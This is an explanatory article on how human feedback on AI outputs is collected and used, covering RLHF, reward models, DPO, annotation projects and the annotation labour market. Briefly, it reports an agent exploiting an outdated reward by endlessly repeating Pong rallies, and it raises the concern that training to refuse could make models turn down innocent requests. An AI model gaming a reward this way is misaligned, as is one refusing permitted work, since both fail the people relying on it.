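# Annotation platforms and crowdsourcing for collecting human feedback on AI outputs

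## What is human feedback on AI outputs, and how does it train a model?

Human feedback on AI outputs consists of people's judgements about what AI models produce, such as which of two answers is better, whether a summary leaves something out, or how a reply should have read. Developers use these judgements to train and test models. An annotator is a person who judges, compares, corrects or writes AI outputs for either purpose. Developers usually find annotators through an annotation platform, meaning the software and the organisation that recruit them, show them tasks, check their work and pay them. The best-known way to train on the judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention in 2022, when OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT.

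The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives an example of the kind of choice involved, in which two responses offer nearly the same advice in different tones. A user writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." The blunt response tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm response calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests one quick run-through now, and then says it is fine to rest.

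Suppose an annotator sees both and picks the warm one. The platform stores the prompt, both responses and the choice as a record called a preference comparison. This doesn't immediately change the language model. The developer later pools the record with tens of thousands of others and trains a separate model, the reward model, to score any response in a way that reflects choices like these. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. A different user, dreading a job interview, may now get a warmer reply, although no annotator saw that user's message. A single comparison has almost no effect, but a tendency across thousands of them can change how the model answers everybody.

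### Why developers ask people

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a large part of the web. The resulting model continues documents rather than answering questions. When Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. A model with further training gave a two-sentence answer.

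That further training needs some standard of a good answer. For some tasks, a program can check the answer by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running tests on code. Much of what users want can't be checked this way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, which depends on creativity, pace and plot, none of which a program can verify. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two leading models of early 2025, and asks which is better. A reader can choose within seconds, but would find it much harder to write down the rule behind the choice or to write a better poem.

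The same gap between recognising and specifying motivated the paper from which current practice descends. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train software agents on tasks for which people can "recognize" the desired behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so as to earn more of it. Normally a programmer writes the reward function. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which clip looked better. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, in under an hour of human time. (The researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves; contractors judged most of the standard tasks.)

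They asked for comparisons instead of scores because, in their experience, people gave consistent comparisons much more easily. Comparisons also had a separate advantage in some of their experiments. When a simulated judge that never erred gave the feedback, agents learned robotics tasks much better from comparisons than from exact scores, but neither form of feedback was reliably better on Atari video games.

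An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and having a person watch all of it would be too expensive. The reward model avoids this expense by predicting the person's choices and evaluating the agent in their place. In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

AI systems were learning from human judgements before 2017. A system called TAMER, for example, learned from people's scores of an agent's actions in 2008. After the 2017 paper, researchers moved from games to text, applying the method to language models in 2019 and to summarisation in 2020. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used it to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's direct forerunner of ChatGPT. By 2026, the RLHF Book describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training", which is everything developers do to a model after the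 initial training on web text. Much of the rest is imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

### From comparisons to a changed model

Developers normally begin by training a model to imitate answers written by people. For InstructGPT, annotators wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts so that it would respond to an instruction instead of continuing it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the simplest form of the next stage, RLHF, into four steps: annotators rank outputs, and the developer aggregates the rankings, trains a reward model on them, and uses the reward model to train the language model further. Readers can follow all four steps with real numbers in HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA.

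**Comparisons.** Wang and colleagues took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and had two different language models, from a set of 17, respond to each. Three to five annotators independently rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and justified their rating in a sentence or two.

**Aggregation** turns several judgements of one pair into training data by taking a majority vote, averaging them or preserving the split. Wang and colleagues averaged the three judgements that were closest together and rounded the result to a whole number. If four annotators gave the presentation example +2, +2, +1 and −1, the −1 would be dropped and the rest would average 1.67, which rounds to +2 in favour of the warm response. If the three closest judgements spanned more than two points, they discarded the pair,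 reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. They also excluded pairs that came out at zero from the reward model's training. These steps remove a good deal of disagreement before the reward model is trained.

**Reward model.** A reward model is usually a language model with one alteration. In place of the part that predicts the next word, developers fit a small layer that outputs a single number. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. The scores come from fitting a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

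P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of responses A and B. Suppose the reward model gives the warm response a score of 2 and the blunt one a score of 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks the warm response is 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

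Training uses the formula to estimate the unknown scores from the annotators' known choices. For each comparison, the developer computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the annotator chose. If the model scores the warm response 1 point above the blunt one, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose the warm response and 1.31 when they chose the blunt one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty, making larger adjustments for choices the model had rated unlikely.

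The formula assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality, and it treats any departure from that scale as noise. If 100 annotators judge the presentation example and 73 choose the warm response, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 1. The gap is the same whether all 100 were wavering and leaned towards warmth, or 73 firmly wanted warmth and 27 firmly wanted bluntness. Christiano and colleagues did allow for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, but this covers slips of attention and still assumes a common scale. Coyne argues that noise is often a fair description when annotators stand in for the developer's own judgement, but a poor one when the aim is to learn what a divided community thinks.

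**Further training of the language model.** The language model generates responses to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT. None had human labels, so the annotators' preferences influenced this stage only through the reward model's scores.

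Developers add a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage, because the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what annotators judged. The strength of the penalty, usually written β, strongly affects how the trained model behaves when annotators are split. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the known solution for the ideal case, in which training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is its score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, a model trained with β at 1 gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, the same share as the annotators who preferred it. With β at 0.1, the model favours that response by about 22,000 to 1. Real training stops short of the ideal, but a weak penalty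 can still turn a moderate majority among annotators into near-uniform behaviour by the model.

Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3-Preference to raise the Arena Hard score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, from 62.4 to 87.0. Arena Hard is a set of 500 difficult user prompts on which another language model judges the responses, so the score is only indirect evidence of what people would prefer. The result depended heavily on the reward model. One trained on the multilingual part of the data did better than the English one on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models score correct responses above subtly wrong ones (82.4% against 79.9%), but the language model trained with it reached only 69.8 on Arena Hard. Evidently, a reward model's accuracy at judging pairs doesn't reliably predict how good a model its scores will produce. The English reward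 model was also easily swayed by length, picking the correct response 84.6% of the time when both were concise but 59.8% when the wrong one was wordier. Some of the gain on Arena Hard could therefore be due to style, though these figures don't establish that.

A reward model can also go out of date. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips had captured only part of what makes play good, and the agent optimised that part. To prevent this, they kept asking for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. Ouyang and colleagues also describe collecting new comparisons on the current best model and repeating the later steps.

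Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. It raises the probability of each chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. Its derivation still uses the Bradley-Terry formula or a similar one, so the assumption of a common scale remains.

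### Feedback for training and feedback for evaluation

When an annotator compares two responses, the developer can use the comparison to train the model or to measure its performance, and the annotator's screen can look the same in both cases. Feedback used for evaluation is informative only if the developer keeps it separate from the training data.

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training. During training, they told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers attributed this difference in priorities to design decisions they had left for later work.

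Annotators preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Because these annotators had also supplied the training comparisons, the model might have merely picked up their particular tastes. OpenAI therefore hired a second group who had produced no training data, and they favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose comparisons they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%.

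This is fairly good evidence that the improvement did not depend on a few individuals. It is weaker evidence about people in general, since the second group came through the same vendors as the first, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people". They also note that the annotators had not written the prompts and had to guess from the text alone what each user wanted, which affects both training and evaluation.

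## How is one piece of feedback collected, step by step?

Before an annotator chooses between two responses, the project's organisers decide which prompt to show, which models should answer it and what the annotator should value. Afterwards, they decide whose judgements to accept and what to store. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) documents these decisions in detail for a family of Polish language models built by six research institutions. Annotators began producing preference comparisons for the models in September 2024.

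### From a prompt to a stored comparison

An operator first chooses which prompts to collect judgements on. The existing preference data was mostly in English, carried unsuitable licences or came from proprietary models, so Kocoń and colleagues had 33 trained annotators write most of the prompts. The rest came from adapting English datasets, paraphrasing with language models and converting Polish question-and-answer data. The prompts ranged from requests for recipes and CVs to Polish political controversies and deliberate attempts to draw out harmful answers. The team also machine-translated English preference data, but only about 5% of the examples passed human checks.

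A project can also look for failures. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) wanted to align a model with a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts put questions to three models and kept a question only if at least one response was unacceptable. They would drop the question from the user panicking about a presentation if all three models gave acceptable advice. This rule saves expensive expert time, but the resulting prompts poorly represent what users usually ask.

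The operator then chooses which models will answer each prompt and how many answers to show. Kocoń and colleagues used several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For some responses, they gave the models hidden instructions to be biased, misleading, rambling or too terse, so that annotators had a wider range of faults to judge. They drew four responses per prompt at random for ranking and two for rating. Sencar and colleagues settled on three answers after finding that a larger number of long answers overburdened their experts.

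Recruiters must decide what a good annotator should be able to do. About 40% of Kocoń and colleagues' Polish annotators already worked on the project, and the rest came through an outside contractor. The 70 outside applicants rated model responses, corrected faulty Polish, wrote better answers where the model had failed, and explained their low ratings. Kocoń and colleagues selected those whose ratings matched those of experts and whose explanations were clear.

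Successful applicants then had to pass calibration. They judged 100 items that experts had already answered, received individual reports, and discussed mistakes and difficult cases in groups. Only those whose agreement with the experts reached a set threshold moved on to live work. Calibration presumably makes annotators more consistent partly by teaching them the organisers' reading of the guidelines, so the choice of threshold also affects how much independent judgement remains.

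On the ranking screen, annotators saw four responses in random order, without the models' names, and ranked them by correctness and helpfulness. They considered fluency, safety, fairness, coherence and length only when responses were close. The operator must also decide what annotators do when an item doesn't fit the form. In this case, they could write their own answer if all four were bad, declare a tie in exceptional cases, or skip the item. On the rating screen, annotators scored a single response from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, or entered a code for problems such as an unjustified refusal or an answer in the wrong language. The organisers capped skipping at 40% for ranking and 5% for rating.

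Routing is the choice of who sees which item and how many people judge it. Kocoń and colleagues sent controversial, toxic and adversarial prompts only to specially trained staff at NASK, a Polish research institute. External annotators received neutral prompts, which would probably include the one about the presentation. This protected external annotators from distressing material and gave the hardest cases to people trained for them, but it also meant that all judgements on the most contested subjects came from staff at one institution.

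Senior annotators then reviewed samples from each batch for extreme ratings, frequent skipping, heavy use of the problem codes and signs of fatigue. For each anomaly, they had to decide whether the fault lay with the annotator, the item or the guidelines. For example, inconsistent ratings led to feedback for the annotator, while conflicting judgements on similar prompts could reveal a gap in the guidelines.

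Finally, the team converted the accepted judgements into pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A ranking of four responses yields up to six pairs, or ten if the annotator has added a fifth. Version 4 of the corpus, from October 2024, contained 57,374 pairs, of which 55,067 came from 8,757 rankings and 2,307 from 10,242 individual ratings. The paper's abstract mentions a dataset of 100,000.

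To make a pair from ratings, Kocoń and colleagues averaged the seven scores for each response and preferred the response with the higher average. This rule is questionable because a response that scores 2 for correctness and 5 for everything else (average 4.57) beats one that scores 5 for correctness and 4 for everything else (average 4.14). They also had different annotators rate the two responses in a pair, so a response could win because its annotator was more generous. They planned to exclude the pairs with the very lowest scores for correctness or helpfulness from later versions, but this would not remove the example above. Ratings supplied only 4% of the pairs, so the damage to this corpus was probably small.

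The team stored each response with the annotator's identifier, the type of task, any problem codes and whether the annotator had submitted the judgement. Scripts removed empty, duplicated and mismatched records, and any that appeared in both the training and test sets. Keeping the original rank order lets a developer build pairs by a different rule later, as the team did when they made a stricter subset that always used the top response as the chosen one.

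### How written guidelines settle a choice

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference used a much larger workforce of over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Wang and colleagues recruited them through two managed vendors, Scale AI for general, science and coding prompts, and Translated for prompts in 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science prompts, software engineering work experience for coding prompts, and fluency in the relevant language for non-English prompts.

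The prompts and responses came from a companion dataset, *HelpSteer3* (2025), which contains people's written feedback and edits. Some prompts were the latest message in a longer conversation. To avoid using text generated by ChatGPT, Wang and colleagues replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with replies from models they had chosen. A user's next message might then respond to something that wasn't in the new reply, but the team found this was rare in the hundred or so conversations they inspected.

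An annotator on this project first had to decide whether to judge the item. The guidelines list reasons to skip a prompt, including personal information, events after July 2024, unsafe requests and requests for medical, legal or financial advice. One example of such a request is "What should I do if I'm feeling depressed or suicidal?" The annotator would have to decide whether to also skip a prompt from a user who is panicking about a presentation.

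If the item was kept, the annotator rated each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and explained the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. The annotator then compared the responses. The strength of the preference had to fit those scores, and "much better" required a gap of at least two points in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues told annotators to prioritize helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. Annotators could search the web to check facts but were not allowed to get help from language models.

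None of the five scales measures warmth. An annotator who valued it could raise the warm response's score for overall helpfulness, which covers any quality the other scales miss. But an annotator who considered the two responses tied was instructed to prefer the shorter one, which might well be the blunt response. The record would then show a slight preference for the blunt response, even though the annotator had none.

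Wang and colleagues discarded outlying judgements and dropped any item for which even one annotator had chosen "neither response is valid". They acknowledge that this filtering contributes to the very high agreement in the published data. The two vendors' annotators also used the preference scale differently. Scale AI's annotators tended to rate one response as clearly better, while ratings from Translated's annotators clustered around zero. The researchers suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and so produced more similar responses. Because the vendors worked on different prompts, the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

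### The operation behind InstructGPT

OpenAI's 2022 operation for InstructGPT was far smaller and depended more on direct contact between researchers and annotators. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. They trained the contractors for the project and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

Applicants took a four-part screening test. They flagged sensitive text and ranked responses by quality, and the researchers measured how often these judgements matched their own. This favoured people who already judged much as the researchers did. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this last question to look for a team with broad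 coverage. The pass marks were about 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for writing, but the final selection was subjective.

For each prompt, an annotator scored every response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. On another screen, the annotator ranked all four to nine responses to that prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. Ranking made collection much faster, but the comparisons are not independent, because an annotator who misreads the prompt may get many of them wrong together. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training data that did not carry over to new examples. They solved this by processing all comparisons from the same prompt together. They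 encouraged annotators to mark ties, but left the ties out of training.

Annotators who supplied training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The second group, whom OpenAI hired only for evaluation, agreed 77.3% of the time. Nobody had screened the second group, so this level of agreement evidently didn't depend on the screening test, though the researchers had not set out to measure the test's effect.

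Nineteen annotators answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. These figures are rough because about half the team did not reply and each respondent accounts for roughly five percentage points.

Ouyang and colleagues changed their instructions as the work went on. They first asked annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They asked about specific features instead, such as violent content. The largest change came later, when they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness over helpfulness. Even in the final evaluation, annotators were to prefer a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless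 the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

The researchers had not applied the stricter priorities during training because they were still working out when a model should refuse a request. A model that learned to refuse might also turn down innocent requests, and the acceptable risk varies by application. A ranking from the training data and one from the evaluation can therefore reflect different priorities. Anyone reusing these rankings needs to know which version of the instructions the annotator had.

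For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic, another AI developer, had crowdworkers talk with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two possible responses. Because these workers wrote the messages themselves, they knew what they meant, whereas OpenAI's workers had to infer what a customer wanted. However, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, so the subjects depended on the interests of a small group. Anthropic assessed these prolific workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, rather than on whether their choices agreed with anyone else's.

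In another part of the project, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of two responses, so the same click had opposite meanings in the two tasks. If a developer pooled the data without labelling each choice by task, the reward model would learn to favour some of the responses that Anthropic wanted to discourage.

### What each form of feedback records

Each form of feedback preserves a different part of an annotator's judgement. The table gives invented records for the prompt about the presentation.

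| Form | Possible record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | The warm response is better | The reason, and whether either response is good |
| Ranking | Warm, then two other responses, then blunt | The size of the gaps |
| Point scale | Helpfulness: warm 5, blunt 3 | The words that lowered the score |
| Highlighted span | The remark about overthinking, marked as dismissive | Faults the annotator left unmarked |
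| Rewriting | The blunt response with that remark replaced | The reason for each edit |
| Free-text reason | "It calms the user before giving advice" | A score that training can use directly |
| Rubric | Suggests one manageable step for tonight: yes | Qualities that the rubric's author did not list |

More detailed feedback doesn't have to take much longer to collect. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared two long answers about a document, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. This took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison. The difference was probably small because annotators spent most of their time reading, so the percentage increase could be larger for short chatbot replies.

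A language model then rewrote each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each fix produced a new training pair, with the revised version as the preferred response. CH-Wang and colleagues got an average of about ten pairs from material that would otherwise have given one. In human evaluation, the model trained on these pairs had an Elo score of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 73% of head-to-head comparisons. The experiment was small, with 277 annotated responses, one model of 8 billion parameters and 40 prompts in the human evaluation, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The result is still promising, given how little annotation time the method adds.

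Having people rewrite responses costs more, but it gives the model an example to imitate as well as one to avoid. Experts working with Sencar and colleagues labelled model responses as great, acceptable or unacceptable. When a model failed, they wrote a new answer, edited an existing one or adapted material from other sources. Pairing satisfactory answers with unacceptable ones produced 5,386 preference pairs without a separate round of comparisons.

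The senior experts then judged the trained models blind on 150 new prompts. They preferred a model trained on the curated answers in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. When they compared that model with one also trained on the preference pairs, they preferred the one with the pairs in 28.0% of judgements and the one without them in 20.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the curated answers. Some of it may be due to length, because the models trained on those answers wrote substantially longer responses and the judges tended to prefer longer ones.

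Rubrics make expert judgment reusable, which is particularly important in professional work. Suppose a developer wants a model to advise tenants about their leases. No program can test the advice as it would test code, and an annotator without legal training may prefer the more fluent answer. A lawyer could choose better, but a choice between two responses is little help in grading the next thousand that the model generates during reinforcement learning. The lawyer can instead write a rubric for a particular lease, with criteria such as identifying the unlawful deposit clause, giving the correct notice period and not promising that the tenant will win. Another language model can then grade any number of responses against it. The developer needs the lawyer once per task instead of once per response, and can see which criterion a poor response failed.

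Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, drew on work with rubrics when they trained a model for AI search on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. They applied one set of criteria to every query, so these were not rubrics written for individual tasks, but the method shows how a list of criteria can become a reward. They separated essential requirements, such as factual grounding and correct format, from desirable qualities, such as conciseness. Each criterion receives a score between 0 and 1, either from a fixed rule or from a language model. The reward for a response is

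R = B × U, where B = [∏ (sᵢ + δ)/(1 + δ)]^(1/m)

U is a weighted average of the scores for desirable qualities, s₁ to sₘ are the scores for the m essential requirements, and δ is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable when a score is zero. Suppose there are three essential requirements, δ is 0.01, and U is 0.9. A response that meets all three requirements earns 0.9. One that meets two and completely fails the third has a B of about 0.21, so its reward is about 0.19. With a plain average of the essential scores, B would be 0.67 and the reward 0.6, and the model could more easily make up for false statements with a pleasant style.

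People still had to check the language models that did the grading. Wu and colleagues had one group of annotators score responses without seeing the grader's reasoning, and another group score them after seeing that reasoning and the cited evidence. The reasoning can help people notice subtle errors, but they may also trust it too readily. Senior experts settled disagreements between the two groups. In a live test on RedNote, the trained model reduced the rate of repeated searches by 2.81% compared with the existing system. That test covered the entire system, so it does not show how much the criteria contributed.

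### Annotation software and its logs

A team can run open-source annotation software itself, buy the work from a company with its own platform, or build a system. Kocoń and colleagues used Argilla, an open-source tool, for ranking and rating single responses. For live conversations, they used a separate system called Arena, in which annotators chose among three responses at each of four to ten turns. Both systems logged the work automatically and tracked versions. Label Studio and Potato are other open-source tools that let a team define its own questions and labels. With any of these, the team controls what the software stores but has to find and supervise the annotators separately.

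Some research software accepts several forms of feedback at once. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) and *RLHF-Blender* (2023) describe interfaces in which people judge recorded segments of a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour instead of chatbot text. Both systems convert the different kinds of feedback into a standard format for training, which makes them easier to compare or combine. However, a team that kept only the converted version could lose details such as an annotator's reasons.

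When a vendor supplies both the annotators and the platform, the developer may publish only a summary of who did the work. Wang and colleagues report the annotators' locations as percentages for each part of their dataset. For the coding part, 25.3% were in the United States, 19.9% in India and 15.4% in Egypt. Readers cannot tell from these percentages whether annotators in different countries preferred different answers to the same prompt, because that would require a location, or at least an anonymous identifier, attached to each judgement.

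A system built for a single project can record exactly what its researchers want, but what they want may change. Ouyang and colleagues changed the questions on their labelling screen during the project, so some prompts lack labels that others have. Sencar and colleagues built a platform that logged every prompt, model response and label, and linked them to answers that experts wrote in separate web forms. Their dataset classes an answer as model-generated only if the expert adopted it word for word, so the human-written category can include model answers that an expert lightly edited. One of the three teams has 99.8% of its answers in the human-written category, but that figure does not measure how much of the text its experts wrote themselves.

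## Who employs the annotators, and on what terms?

Large developers often hire annotators through outside suppliers. NVIDIA bought the judgements in HelpSteer3-Preference from two companies, and OpenAI found its InstructGPT annotators through a vendor and a freelance marketplace. The type of supplier largely determines who sets the annotators' pay, who trains them and who keeps the records.

### What the buyer controls

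A marketplace is a platform where anyone with a task can hire from an open pool of workers. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which ran from 2005 until 30 September 2026. Buyers could reach its workers directly or through SageMaker Ground Truth, a data-labelling service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*, a Ground Truth buyer chose the price per task, how long a worker had to finish it, how long it stayed available and how many workers labelled each item.

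Paying by the task rewards workers for rushing unless the buyer checks the work. Suppose a developer had posted the two replies to the user panicking about a presentation and paid three workers 10 cents each to compare them. The comparison would have cost 30 cents plus Amazon's fee. A worker who read both replies carefully and took two minutes would have earned $3 an hour, while one who clicked after 20 seconds would have earned $18 an hour.

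Buyers could also refuse to pay. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), they had 30 days to approve or reject a completed task, after which Amazon approved it automatically. The workers were independent contractors, and AWS told buyers not to send them confidential or personal information, which would have excluded many real chatbot conversations.

Prolific, a British marketplace that began by finding participants for academic studies, lets buyers select people by characteristics such as age or country and sets a minimum hourly rate. Toloka began in 2014 as a marketplace inside the Russian technology company Yandex. It has since left Yandex and now also sells managed projects.

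A managed vendor recruits, trains and supervises annotators and sells the finished data. Scale AI and Surge AI are the largest American examples. The developer writes the guidelines, or approves the vendor's version, and decides whether to accept the data. It has much less influence over individual annotators and may never learn what they earn. AWS also lists vendors for its own customers. According to AWS's *Subscribe to vendor workforces*, the available details include the number of workers and the hours they work, which a buyer can use to estimate cost and time.

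The gap between the buyer's price and the worker's pay can be wide. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (2023), the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo reported on a contract between OpenAI and Sama, a vendor with staff in Nairobi. OpenAI agreed to pay $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that its price also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. (These workers labelled violent and sexual text for a system that detects it. They did not compare chatbot replies.)

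Networks of professionals supply people with a particular qualification, such as doctors, lawyers or bankers. Mercor recruits them as contractors, partly through recorded video interviews conducted by an AI system. Handshake, a careers site for students and graduates, entered the business in 2025. The developer specifies the expertise it needs and often runs more of the operation itself than it would with a managed vendor. Many of Mercor's customers have the experts work on the customer's own platform, according to Mercor (2026), the company's account of a security breach discussed below. With this arrangement, the developer holds the task screens and logs, while Mercor finds and pays the experts.

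These types of supplier now overlap. Scale AI, for instance, also recruits specialists, and NVIDIA used it to find annotators with science degrees. A company's usual label is therefore a poor guide to any one project, and a buyer has to ask who selected the annotators, who trained them and how much of the price they received.

### The rise and closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk to help label products on its own shopping site, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. The name refers to an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". Workers tagged photographs, transcribed speech and filled in surveys, typically for a few cents a task.

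Krista Pawloski, who began this work in 2008 while on maternity leave, describes the range of jobs in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by the magazine In These Times. She said "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in one day. Another job was to find brick kilns in satellite images so that an AI system could help trace child labour. Moderation jobs exposed workers to hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings. Buyers could use pseudonyms, so workers often had to guess which company they were helping.

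The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* describes how AWS tried to reposition the service in 2018 as a source of training data for machine learning. More than 500,000 people had signed up at some point, though that isn't a count of how many were working in any given week. By then Amazon had competitors, and Pawloski believes it had been withdrawing from the business for years before it closed the platform.

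On 30 June 2026, AWS announced that a group of services would enter maintenance mode, which Classmethod (2026) defines as continued service for existing customers, with no new customers or features. Mechanical Turk, Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI (a service through which people review a model's predictions) stopped accepting new customers on 30 July. In late August, Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk completely.

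Krystal Kauffman had relied on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job after an illness in 2015. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) reports that only a fraction of users saw a banner about the closure on 25 August, and that most of the workers Kauffman met heard of it from one another. Amazon's email followed on 27 August, less than five weeks before the closing date. Amazon gave no reason beyond "an assessment", so the closure alone is weak evidence that AI had made the workers unnecessary. TechRadar notes that some insurance and travel firms still used them and were hurriedly looking for a replacement.

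Accounts differ on whether Ground Truth and Augmented AI also closed. Amazon's notice is ambiguous. It states that the closure "also applies" to both services, but the next sentence says only that customers can no longer choose Mechanical Turk workers when they create a job. Before the closure, AWS told existing customers in *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* that they could continue as normal. Those customers could also use their own staff or hire a vendor. Most likely, both services survive for existing customers and have lost only the Mechanical Turk workforce.

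### From general labour to professional time

As models improved, developers needed more judgements that only trained professionals could make, and companies that could find such people grew very quickly.

Mercor, founded in 2023, had annualised revenue of $100 million in early 2025 and $500 million by that September, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). In October 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion, five times its valuation in February. The company then reported paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That is roughly $50 a day per contractor, or about 35 minutes of paid work, so most of them evidently did not earn a full-time income from Mercor. By June 2026 the company counted nearly five million experts, presumably including many with no current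 project.

Scale AI began with lower-paid work on its Remotasks platform, which recruited heavily in countries such as the Philippines. Washington Post reporters Rebecca Tan and Regine Cabato interviewed 36 current and former workers there in 2023. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for tasks they had finished. Scale replied that such problems were extremely rare and that it kept improving the pay system. It later opened a second platform, Outlier, for writers and subject specialists. Scale's valuation reached $13.8 billion in 2024.

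In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion, which valued the company at roughly $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its work on advanced AI. Meta's shares carried no voting rights, and Scale said that it remained independent and would protect its customers' data. Other AI developers that used Scale still had reason to worry about Meta's stake, because a vendor's instructions to annotators can reveal what a developer is trying to improve.

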